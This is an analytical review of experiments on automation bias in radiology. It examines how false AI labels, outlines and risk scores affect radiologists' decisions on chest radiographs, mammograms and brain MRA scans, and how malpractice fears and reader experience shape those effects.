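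The session without AI always came first, so the radiologists might have become readier to order scans as the study went on. But that would have led to more needless scans for all normal images. On images with a correct "normal" label, the radiologists were more accurate with AI than without, meaning they ordered fewer needless scans.

### Keeping, deleting and outlining the result

The evidence for the paper's two practical recommendations is weaker. Readers requested needless CTs more often when the AI result was to be kept than when it was to be deleted (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). That gap is about two decisions out of 40. A simple paired test on a net change of two decisions would be far from significant, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. It was also one of ten comparisons of error rates that Bernstein and colleagues tested at the usual 0.05 level. In the result's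 favor, the order of the two conditions varied between readers, and readers also missed the four cancers more often when the AI result was to be kept (33.0% against 26.7%), though that difference was not significant. The result is a promising hint that needs a larger study.

The paper's summary overstates the evidence for the box. The key points state that both false negatives and false positives fell when the AI outlined the suspicious region, but the fall in false positives, from 86.0% to 80.5%, was not significant (p = 0.19). The abstract also gives p-values below 0.05 for all comparisons with the no-AI session, but the p-value for false positives with a box was 0.052. These results don't show that deleting the result works better than drawing a box, since the estimate for both was 80.5%, though it was less precise for the box.

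A bigger problem is that the box session always came last, on average almost a year after the first. Bernstein and colleagues put it last so that the boxes would not reveal the suspicious regions before the other sessions. But by then the radiologists had read the same images three times and seen the same labels twice, and the analysis can't separate the effect of the boxes from that of this experience.

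Radiologists missed fewer cancers with boxes than without them (20.7% against 33.0%, p = 0.04), even though the AI had labelled these four images normal and so put no box on any of them. Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the images without one. That may be right, but the radiologists were also seeing the same radiographs for the fourth time, which could have had the same effect.

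Still, a box could plausibly help radiologists recognize a false "abnormal" label. They can inspect the outlined spot and decide that it is a nipple shadow or a rib, whereas the word "Abnormal" in a corner gives them nothing specific to check. Kunar and Watson's finding that random boxes mislead people doesn't contradict this, because they compared showing a box with showing no AI output, while Bernstein and colleagues compared a label plus a box with the label alone.

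### The liability motive

Bernstein and colleagues attribute the effect of keeping the AI result on file to radiologists' fear of being sued. If a radiologist overrules an "abnormal" label that stays on file and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can point out that the software found the tumour and the radiologist dismissed it. If the radiologist instead orders a scan that comes back clear, the patient has much less to sue over. Co-author Grayson Baird says in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* that it doesn't matter if a radiologist was "right 100 times in disagreeing with the AI", because the one mistake is in the patient's file.

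Radiologists' fear of lawsuits has some basis. According to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images.

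The radiologists in the Brown experiment knew they could not be sued, so their fear of liability may have been weaker than it would be at work. Or they may not have thought about lawsuits at all, and may just have been reluctant to contradict a result that the experimenter had read aloud and promised to save.

### What mock jurors made of an overruled AI

The Brown group then tested whether the fear is justified. In an experiment published in 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient or the patient's family was suing, 652 of them about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. As Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, explain, participants answered a single yes-or-no question about whether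 the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. "No" counted as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| Version of the case | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
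| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but more participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had correctly found the abnormality. Their share rose by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer, both statistically significant increases. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share did not fall significantly unless participants also learned how rarely the AI's negative results were wrong. These results give radiologists a reason to follow an "abnormal" label they doubt, but little reason to follow a "normal" one.

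Telling participants that half of the AI's positive results were wrong removed the penalty for the bleed but reduced it only a little for the cancer. Michael Bernstein, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they know AI makes mistakes. Real error rates might help the defence even more. In the earlier screening example, about 95% of the alerts were false, and a juror who knew that might think it reasonable to dismiss one.

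A second experiment, from March 2026, reused the brain-bleed case with 282 new participants. In both versions, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing the AI result. When the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 did (52.9%). That is close to the 56.3% for no AI in the earlier experiment, so an independent first reading seems to remove most of the increase in participants siding with the plaintiff when the radiologist disagrees with the AI. The extra reading takes time, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh that trade-off for itself.

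The mock jurors in the Brown experiments answered one question about a short written case, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The patient also had the disease in every case, so no participant had to judge a radiologist who followed a false finding and put a healthy person through needless tests. Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up when radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI.

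Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine getting the results of a lung scan. When a radiologist alone described a small nodule as low-risk and advised another scan in six months, participants rated their agreement with the advice at 4.57 out of 6. Agreement with the same advice was 4.01 when an AI had recommended immediate tests. Agreement did not fall when a radiologist recommended immediate tests against the AI's advice (4.63). Participants did not know who was right, and neither does a radiologist deciding whether to overrule a label. Even participants who generally prefer less medical care did not respond favorably to the radiologist who advised less than the AI.

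Physicians, like laypeople, may judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians, among others, to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. Physicians' views matter here because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, not lay juries. The physicians rated a nonstandard dose 6.07 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it, and 5.31 when the AI had recommended the standard dose. When the doctor gave the standard dose, the AI's advice made no significant difference to their ratings. The case concerned treatment, though, and physicians may judge a disputed image differently.

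Fear of liability may also fade with use. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed hospital staff in Glasgow before and after their hospitals began using AI to prioritise chest radiographs. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overruling it. However, these were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the software still influenced at least one radiologist, who said it sometimes overcalled the hila, where the blood vessels and airways enter the lungs, in young people. The radiologist would have reported those images as normal without AI, but asked a colleague for a second opinion because the software had called them abnormal.

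## Reader experience: wrong mammogram categories and false aneurysm marks

The Brown experiment shows that a false label can sway radiologists, but not which radiologists are most at risk. Two experiments that grouped readers by experience support the natural guess that beginners are, but their results for experts differ. Very experienced radiologists in one experiment often erred when a simulated AI suggested the wrong mammogram category, but those in the other resisted false marks on brain scans.

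### Wrong BI-RADS suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). A program that the radiologists believed was a working AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

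| | Inexperienced (11 readers) | Moderately experienced (11) | Very experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Correct ratings when the AI was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Upward bias score | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The "moderately experienced" radiologists were still fairly new to mammography. The reading times in the table, from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, suggest the experiment mostly compared 22 relative beginners with five experts. The moderately experienced group did have more general experience than the inexperienced group, averaging 5.4 years against 2.8, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

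When the AI was right, all three groups chose the correct category about four times in five. The experts' extra decade of practice made a difference only when the AI was wrong. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced readers averaged two or three correct ratings and the experts five or six. Thomas Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the team had expected wrong suggestions to affect beginners but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced radiologists.

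These drops in accuracy overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents working without AI matched an expert panel's exact category in 46.6% of readings. If the beginners in the Dratsch experiment would have done about as well alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 33 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. This split is only a rough illustration because the two groups read different mammograms.

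Following the AI was also a fairly good policy in this test. It was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Weighting the figures in the table by the number of right and wrong suggestions gives overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the experts. The inexperienced group would have done better by deferring every time. They seem to have partly recognized this, since they rated their own BI-RADS skills at a median of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy at 9.

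### Suggestions that were too high

The accuracy figures cover all 12 wrong suggestions, whether too high or too low, so they don't show how often radiologists accept false findings. A suggestion that was too low can only hide disease, and one that was too high may just exaggerate a suspicion that was already there, as when it moves a mammogram from category 4 to category 5.

Dratsch and colleagues therefore also scored how far the radiologists followed suggestions that were too high. The inexperienced group averaged 4.0, significantly above the middle group's 2.4 and the experts' 1.2. By this measure, experience gave a lot of protection, since the experts' upward bias was less than a third of the inexperienced group's. However, the experts still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

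A larger experiment by some of the same researchers shows the direction of the errors more clearly. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms with a simulated AI. The AI gave the wrong category for eight of the 30 breasts, four too high and four too low. Six of these ratings were off by one category and the other two were off by two categories.

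The radiologists' ratings were correct 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their ratings were too high in 58% of the cases where the suggestion was too high, and too low in 73% of the cases where it was too low. The radiologists were therefore somewhat better at resisting false alarms than false reassurance.

The AI didn't cause all of that 58%. In nearly half of the cases where a radiologist chose too high a category, the radiologist had seen a correct suggestion from the AI and gone higher anyway. Most of those breasts were in category 2 (a benign finding). The response also varied between images. The AI's largest upward error produced some of the largest human errors, but for another breast that the AI overrated, the radiologists' average rating didn't rise.

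Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report no significant difference in average error between radiologists with more and less mammography experience. This seems to contradict the Dratsch result, but average error was probably a poor measure for this comparison. Readers with little and much experience of AI or CAD had average errors of 0.05 and 0.06 of a category, respectively. Since 36% of all ratings were off by at least one category, the averages can only be that small if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. A radiologist who followed every wrong suggestion would also have averaged close to zero, because the upward and downward errors in the suggestions were balanced. If the comparison by mammography experience used the same averages, it could not have detected a difference in how readily radiologists followed the AI. The sample also included few high-volume readers,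 and more than half of the radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

### False marks on brain arteries

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested a commercial AI system using actual mistakes it had made. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of a brain artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. The study used 20 time-of-flight MR angiography scans, a type of MRI that shows arteries by detecting moving blood. The scans came from a Munich radiology practice that routinely uses the system.

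Ten scans had at least one false mark, and the other ten had only correct ones. Five of the false marks were on vascular loops, where an artery bends back on itself. Three were on infundibula, funnel-shaped widenings at the start of a small branch, and two were on perforators, small arteries that run into the brain tissue. All three are normal structures that can look like a small aneurysm.

Two senior neuroradiologists decided what each scan showed, and they agreed on all 20. Only one patient had also undergone digital subtraction angiography (DSA), the most reliable test, which uses a catheter and dye to X-ray the arteries. A mark that the neuroradiologists called false could in principle have been on a real aneurysm, but the most experienced of the nine test readers agreed with them on every scan without seeing the AI's output.

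The nine readers were in three groups of three: residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology, board-certified radiologists, and neuroradiologists with 4 to 14 years in the field. Each read every scan once with AI and once without, an average of 45 days apart. Kim and colleagues first showed them five examples of correct marks to build their trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The readers didn't know the purpose of the study or how many scans had false marks. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present) and recommended either no follow-up, another MRI, or DSA.

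The first four rows of the table cover the ten falsely marked spots, which gives 30 readings per group. The other rows cover all 20 scans.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly not present", without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| "Certainly not present", with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| MRI follow-up recommended, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
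| MRI follow-up recommended, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Share of aneurysms found, without and with AI | 69%, 100% | 97%, 97% | 94%, 97% |
| Specificity, without and with AI | 81%, 66% | 70%, 79% | 88%, 94% |
| Average reading time, without and with AI | 228 s, 164 s | 157 s, 126 s | 154 s, 118 s |

The residents were certain there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of their readings without AI, but in only 23.3% with it. For the very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both with and without AI. The middle group's ratings shifted slightly towards suspicion with AI, but the change was not statistically significant.

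### Confident readings that changed

Most of the ratings that rose with AI had been "certainly not present" without it. False marks here changed readings that the reader had apparently been sure of, whereas the false label in the Brown experiment often swayed a decision that was already in doubt.

It is harder to say how sure the residents had been. They had to rate every stretch of artery, so someone who never noticed a small loop would have given it a 1, as would someone who inspected the loop and dismissed it. The residents missed nearly a third of the aneurysms without AI, so they probably overlooked harmless bumps too. In some cases, the mark may have shown them a shape they hadn't yet judged, which they then judged wrongly.

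Confidence seemed to better protect readers from being swayed by the AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. The ten residents, who used a commercial mammography system, changed their category in only 3.6% of the readings where they had been fully confident, compared with 23% to 27% where their confidence was 1 or 2 out of 5. But they could see their own earlier rating next to the AI's output, and the AI often reported nothing, so many of the confident readings were never contradicted. The residents in Munich had not read the scans before and saw the AI's mark first.

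Small increases in suspicion led the residents to recommend more follow-up. With AI, they rated 23 of the 30 falsely marked spots above 1 and recommended follow-up for 22, compared with 11 and 10 without AI. Even a rating of "likely not present" therefore seems to have been enough for them to recommend another scan. The increase was entirely in MRI recommendations. The residents recommended DSA, which is invasive and can cause complications, once with AI and once without.

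### What the readers gained

The AI also helped the residents find more aneurysms. The 20 scans contained 12 aneurysms, so the three residents had 36 chances to find one. They found 25 without AI and all 36 with it. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Readers at every level of experience were faster with AI, even though half of the scans had false marks for them to check.

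Average specificity was 79% both with and without AI, but the residents' specificity fell by 15 points while that of the other two groups rose by 9 and 6. With three readers in each group, none of these changes was statistically significant. Only ratings of 3 or 4 counted as positive, so a resident who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" and ordered an MRI did not affect specificity.

False marks may therefore do the most harm to the people who benefit most from correct ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for finding air trapped around the lung, makes the same argument about junior doctors. It cites one experiment in which they improved the most with AI, and the Dratsch experiment, in which they were the most easily misled.

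The balance between gain and loss depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one, and that the AI has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. In 1,000 people, it would then correctly mark 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and falsely mark about 162 of the 980 without. Only one marked person in ten would have an aneurysm. (The paper says one in nine, slightly more than its own assumptions imply.)

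In the experiment, false marks raised the share of spots for which residents recommended follow-up from 10 in 30 to 22 in 30, or by 40 percentage points. Correct marks raised the share of aneurysms they found by 31 points. Applied to the 1,000 people, these figures give:

**extra follow-up examinations: 162 × 0.40 ≈ 65**

**extra aneurysms found: 18 × 0.31 ≈ 6**

A resident working alone would therefore order about 11 needless examinations for each additional aneurysm found. That could be reasonable if the aneurysms are dangerous and the examinations are MRI scans, but many small aneurysms never burst. In practice, a senior radiologist usually checks a resident's reading, and residents who saw nine false marks for every correct one might learn to discount them. The very experienced readers recommended slightly less follow-up with AI than without it.

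### Why experts held firm in one experiment and not the other

Two of the three experts in Munich had six years or less of experience in neuroradiology, while the mammography experts averaged nearly 11 years of reading mammograms, so the Munich experts had not simply been doing the job for longer.

The order of reading cannot explain the Munich readers' resistance either. They had to look at the AI's marks before the original images, which should have made them easier to sway. Both teams began with correct examples, but Dratsch and colleagues showed ten and Kim's team showed five, which may have made Dratsch's readers more trusting. Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who come to trust an AI might "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them", as quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*.

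The error rates may have mattered more. Half of the brain scans had a false mark, whereas 30% of the test mammograms had a wrong category. Sánchez points out that even 30% is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors could make experts more sceptical, because they recognise the first few mistakes and have good reason to doubt the next suggestion, while beginners who miss those mistakes stay as trusting as before. This is a guess, since neither team reports whether readers became harder to mislead as the errors accumulated.

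The effect of one AI being real and the other simulated is less clear. A real system's false marks are more believable because they tend to fall on anatomy that resembles an aneurysm, such as a vascular loop. But a neuroradiologist has seen many of these loops and can recognise them as a familiar source of false alarms. When a researcher assigns the wrong category to a mammogram, the image may offer no such explanation for the error.

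The most convincing explanation is that the aneurysm readers could check the AI's claim. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a brain artery can follow the vessel through neighbouring slices, or rebuild the scan in three dimensions, and see that the supposed bulge is a loop. Kim and colleagues let their readers do both. A radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS category can look at the mammogram again, but that won't settle the choice between two neighbouring categories, because it is partly a matter of judgment.

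Dratsch and colleagues counted only the exact category as correct, so a reading that was one category off counted as an error. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents matched the expert panel exactly less than half the time but came within one category in 88.6% of readings. Some of the mammography experts' errors in Dratsch's study may also have been between neighbouring categories. Such errors can still matter to the patient, since a change from category 3 to category 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan.

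*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gives some support to the idea that it matters whether readers can check the AI's output. In this simulation, 20 residents read written descriptions of breast findings, without images, alongside an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate for a benign case was falsely high, early-stage residents chose the right management 48% of the time, compared with 76% when the estimate was correct. Residents in their fourth or fifth year chose correctly 92% of the time in both conditions. Each percentage comes from only 25 answers.

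The senior residents in that study were far less experienced than the mammography experts, yet the false estimates for benign cases didn't affect their choices. Their task was easier, because the text already described the findings and the false estimates were at least 33 percentage points from the correct ones. But they could tell correct estimates from wrong ones, and weren't just more sceptical of AI. Across all the cases, their median confidence was 5 out of 5 in correct estimates and 1 in wrong ones. The early-stage residents, whose medians were 4 and 3, mostly couldn't tell the difference.

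The two experiments may also disagree less than they appear to. The mammography experts' low accuracy reflects errors in both directions, and their bias towards suggestions that were too high was small compared with the beginners'. The Munich result rests on three people. If false marks made neuroradiologists 10 percentage points less likely to be certain that an artery was normal, only three readings out of 30 would be expected to change, and chance variation could easily obscure that. Individual ratings could also have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out, leaving both totals at 19.

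### Following up a finding the radiologist doubts

Even an expert who isn't persuaded by a false mark may act on it. Two of the radiologists in Munich said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues report that such comments came from some of the more experienced readers, whose ratings the false marks had changed least. No patient could sue in this study, as in the Brown experiment, so the readers' recommendations may understate how much follow-up they would order at work. The Brown group's experiments with mock jurors suggest that the radiologists' legal worry is reasonable.

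Besides the legal pressure, one reader described pressure from referring doctors, who are unsettled when they learn of an AI finding, so that the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Readers also worried that false findings could turn healthy people into patients and lead to invasive procedures such as DSA, which have their own complications. Still, they overwhelmingly preferred a system that marks too much to one that misses aneurysms, and thought it was the radiologist's job to sort out the false marks.

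## An eye-tracking study in which readers rejected false marks

The most experienced readers in Munich were no more suspicious of harmless arteries when the AI had marked them. In a British mammography study, experienced readers even recalled fewer healthy women when they saw false marks than when they had no AI.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme to read 60 mammograms without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system made by Lunit. An eye tracker used cameras to record where on the screen they looked.

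The system scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and outlined every region that scored 10 or more. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong. It had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers, missed 14, and put false marks on 14 of the 20 cancer-free mammograms. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer.

### Fewer recalls of healthy women and of women with cancer

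On the 14 cancer-free mammograms with false marks, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.004 for this change. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% (p = 0.002). In whole cases, those percentages come to the following:

| Recalls by the typical reader | Without AI | With AI |
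|---|---|---|
| 14 cancer-free cases with false marks | 11 | 8 or 9 |
| 14 cancers the AI missed | 10 | 5 or 6 |

So "rejected" needs some qualification. With the false marks on screen, the typical reader still recalled about three in five of these healthy women.

AuntMinnie reproduces one of the normal mammograms. The AI marked the left breast on both views, with a score of 35 each time, and the right breast on one view, with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it. That is much bigger than the median improvement, so the example probably makes the overall result look better than it was.

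Across all 28 cases in the table, the typical reader recalled about 21 women without AI and about 14 with it. Recalls fell whether or not the woman had cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser credits the readers with good judgment about the false marks and attributes the missed cancers to automation bias. But a greater reluctance to recall anyone in the second round could alone have produced both results.

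Readers' trust in the AI when it left an area unmarked could also have produced both. Suppose a reader working alone suspects a patch in the left breast, and the AI later marks only a patch in the right breast. The reader may reject the AI's mark but also drop the original suspicion because the AI didn't mark the left patch. The case would then count as a rejected false mark, even though the reader had followed the AI on the left patch. Comparing the places readers marked in the first round with the places the AI outlined would show how often this could have happened.

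### What the eye movements add

The changes in gaze were small. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. That is about one fewer fixation over a 30-second reading. On cases with false marks, fixations were shorter, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56.

Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall, take the shorter fixations as a sign of "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. Shorter fixations might equally mean that the AI's output made the decision easier. Jiang, Trieu and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 20 readers for *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty* (2026), and found the shortest fixations on mammograms that were easy for both radiologists and AI, and the longest on those hard for both. Either way, a difference of a fiftieth of a second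 does little to explain why a reader would clear two or three more cases out of 14.

Readers took longer on cases with more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with none and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. As with Schwartz and colleagues' timings of older software, though, mammograms with many marks may be harder to read even without them.

A Dutch-led experiment from 2025 shows more clearly how marks redirect attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms both with and without AI. Half of the mammograms were cancer cases. The researchers counted an area of the breast as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation.

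| | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |

With AI, the radiologists spent about a second longer on the cancers and looked at less of the rest of the breast, but they didn't reach the cancers any sooner. This is possibly because they often found them before turning to the AI marks, since RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes comparing their gaze before and after they activated the marks.

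Overall accuracy improved, with the probability of ranking a mammogram with cancer above one without rising from 0.93 to 0.97. The narrower search was therefore worthwhile with this system and these cases. It would be harmful if the AI marked a harmless patch and missed a cancer elsewhere, because readers would pay less attention to the part of the breast containing the cancer. This fits the fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found. But Gommers and colleagues' figures average over right and wrong AI output, so they can't show how false marks affected recall.

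The pattern may also be specific to mammography. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest radiographs, readers shown boxes found lesions sooner but took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

### An unaided specificity of 21%

Taib and colleagues' readers were wrong about nearly four in five of the falsely marked cases before they saw any marks. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) examined the results of 1,258 NHS readers on test cases chosen to be challenging. Those readers cleared 79.2% of the cancer-free breasts. If each reader's decisions about a woman's two breasts were independent, they would have cleared about 63% of cancer-free women, three times the share in the eye-tracking study.

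The most likely reason for the gap is the choice of cases. In the 2025 study, an AI system from the same company, using the same cut-off of 10, falsely flagged only 111 of 882 cancer-free breasts. A set made up entirely of falsely flagged cases will contain a lot of harmless tissue that looks like cancer to both people and software. The readers may also have been more willing to act on a suspicion in a test than at work, as in the Brown experiment. If so, they should also have recalled many of the six cancer-free women whose mammograms the AI left unmarked, though six cases are too few to be sure.

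Whatever its cause, the low baseline made it hard for the study to detect harm from false marks, because the typical reader had three correct decisions that a false mark could overturn and 11 wrong ones that could improve. The low baseline doesn't explain the improvement, however, because hard cases should have been just as hard six weeks later.

### Whether the readers distrusted the marks

Radiologists who used older detection software learned to dismiss nearly all of its marks, and Taib and colleagues' readers might also have become sceptical. They had little previous experience with AI, so they would have had to become so during the second round. They had some opportunity to, because 14 of the 40 cases the researchers classed as true or false positives were false positives.

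But distrust alone can't explain the result. A reader who ignored every mark would read as if there were no AI, so specificity would stay near 21%, and the reader wouldn't miss more cancers because the AI had left them unmarked. Distrust could explain why false marks did no harm, but something else must have brought recalls below the unaided level.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides better evidence of scepticism. Its four second readers saw each case only once, so they couldn't have remembered it from an earlier round. The researchers randomly varied whether the first opinion came from an AI or a colleague, and whether they told the second reader the source. They displayed every opinion as a plain box without a score, so a low score couldn't have reassured the readers.

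Telling the second readers where the opinion came from raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%. The researchers chose at random when to disclose the source, so the increase suggests that beliefs about the source affect how carefully people check. Readers were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI, but this is harder to interpret because the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. The second readers always saw a first opinion, so the experiment can't show whether false marks ever reduced their recalls below the unaided level.

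NHS readers also dismissed many AI recalls when cancer was much rarer. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used records from two London screening centres and replaced the second of the two original readers with an AI. Pairs of readers then settled the disagreements, and at one centre they also reviewed the cases that both the human and the AI had recalled. Their review raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, so they dismissed nearly three-quarters of the false recalls. Some of those recalls had come from the human reader, and in many of the others a human had already cleared the woman, so the pairs had reasons for doubt besides the AI's reputation.

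The pairs also dismissed 93 cases in which the AI had rightly recalled a woman with cancer. In 80 of these, the cancer had originally been found only later, between screening rounds or at the next round. Some of the dismissals are understandable, because the AI hadn't located the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded its position.

### Whether low scores reassured the readers

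The low score could explain the part of the result that distrust can't. In the 2025 study, the developer's recommended cut-off for recall was 10, so a mark with a score of 35 counts as a false finding. To a reader who already finds the patch suspicious, 35 out of 100 may seem to indicate only mild suspicion. But a reader who took the score literally, as a 35% chance of cancer, would have a strong reason to recall, since most women recalled from screening turn out not to have cancer.

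Jessie Gommers gives the same explanation for the Dutch-led results. She told RSNA that a low score "likely reassured radiologists". One woman in that study didn't have cancer, but seven of the 12 radiologists recalled her when reading without AI. Her maximum AI score was below 40. In a case like hers, a low score could prevent several false recalls.

To test the effect of scores more directly, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, asked 43 people without medical expertise to look for clusters of calcifications in artificial images resembling breast tissue. In half of the trials, participants also saw a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the image was to contain a cluster. The researchers spread the scores evenly over the images without a cluster, so the scores carried no information about those images. Compared with the same images shown without a score, false alarms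 fell by more than 13% at scores of 1, 2 and 4, and rose by more than 34% at scores above 7.

People were also less likely to accept a mark when its confidence score was low, but this did not lead them to reject false marks in general. When they clicked on a suspicious spot and a false mark appeared, they typically still reported a cluster about two-thirds of the time. The participants were novices and saw only marks on spots they had chosen to query, so radiologists may respond differently.

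If low scores did reassure Taib and colleagues' readers, specificity should have risen most on the false marks with the lowest scores. Splitting the 14 cases by score would be a useful check, but patches with higher scores probably also look more like cancer. Showing different readers different scores for the same patch would separate the effect of the score from that of the patch's appearance.

### The AI round always came second

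The study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of reading the cases again. The readers may have remembered some of the images, or become calmer about a test full of suspicious tissue. Every case in the second round came with AI output, so there was no second reading without AI for comparison. Having half the readers start with AI would have largely solved this problem.

Hall reports that fixations changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. This hints that familiarity with the images didn't cause the changes, since it should have affected the other cases too. But the changes were so small that similar ones in the other cases could easily have gone undetected. The Brown experiment also put the reading without AI first, and its radiologists ordered more needless scans on falsely labelled images afterwards, so repetition doesn't always make readers more lenient.

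It also seems unlikely that a second reading alone would make experienced readers miss nearly half the cancers they had found six weeks earlier. The lack of AI marks on those cancers probably influenced them. The improvement on false marks was only two or three cases per reader, so repetition could more easily explain it. If the AI caused the improvement, it most plausibly did so by reassuring readers, through low scores or the lack of a mark on the patch they had suspected.

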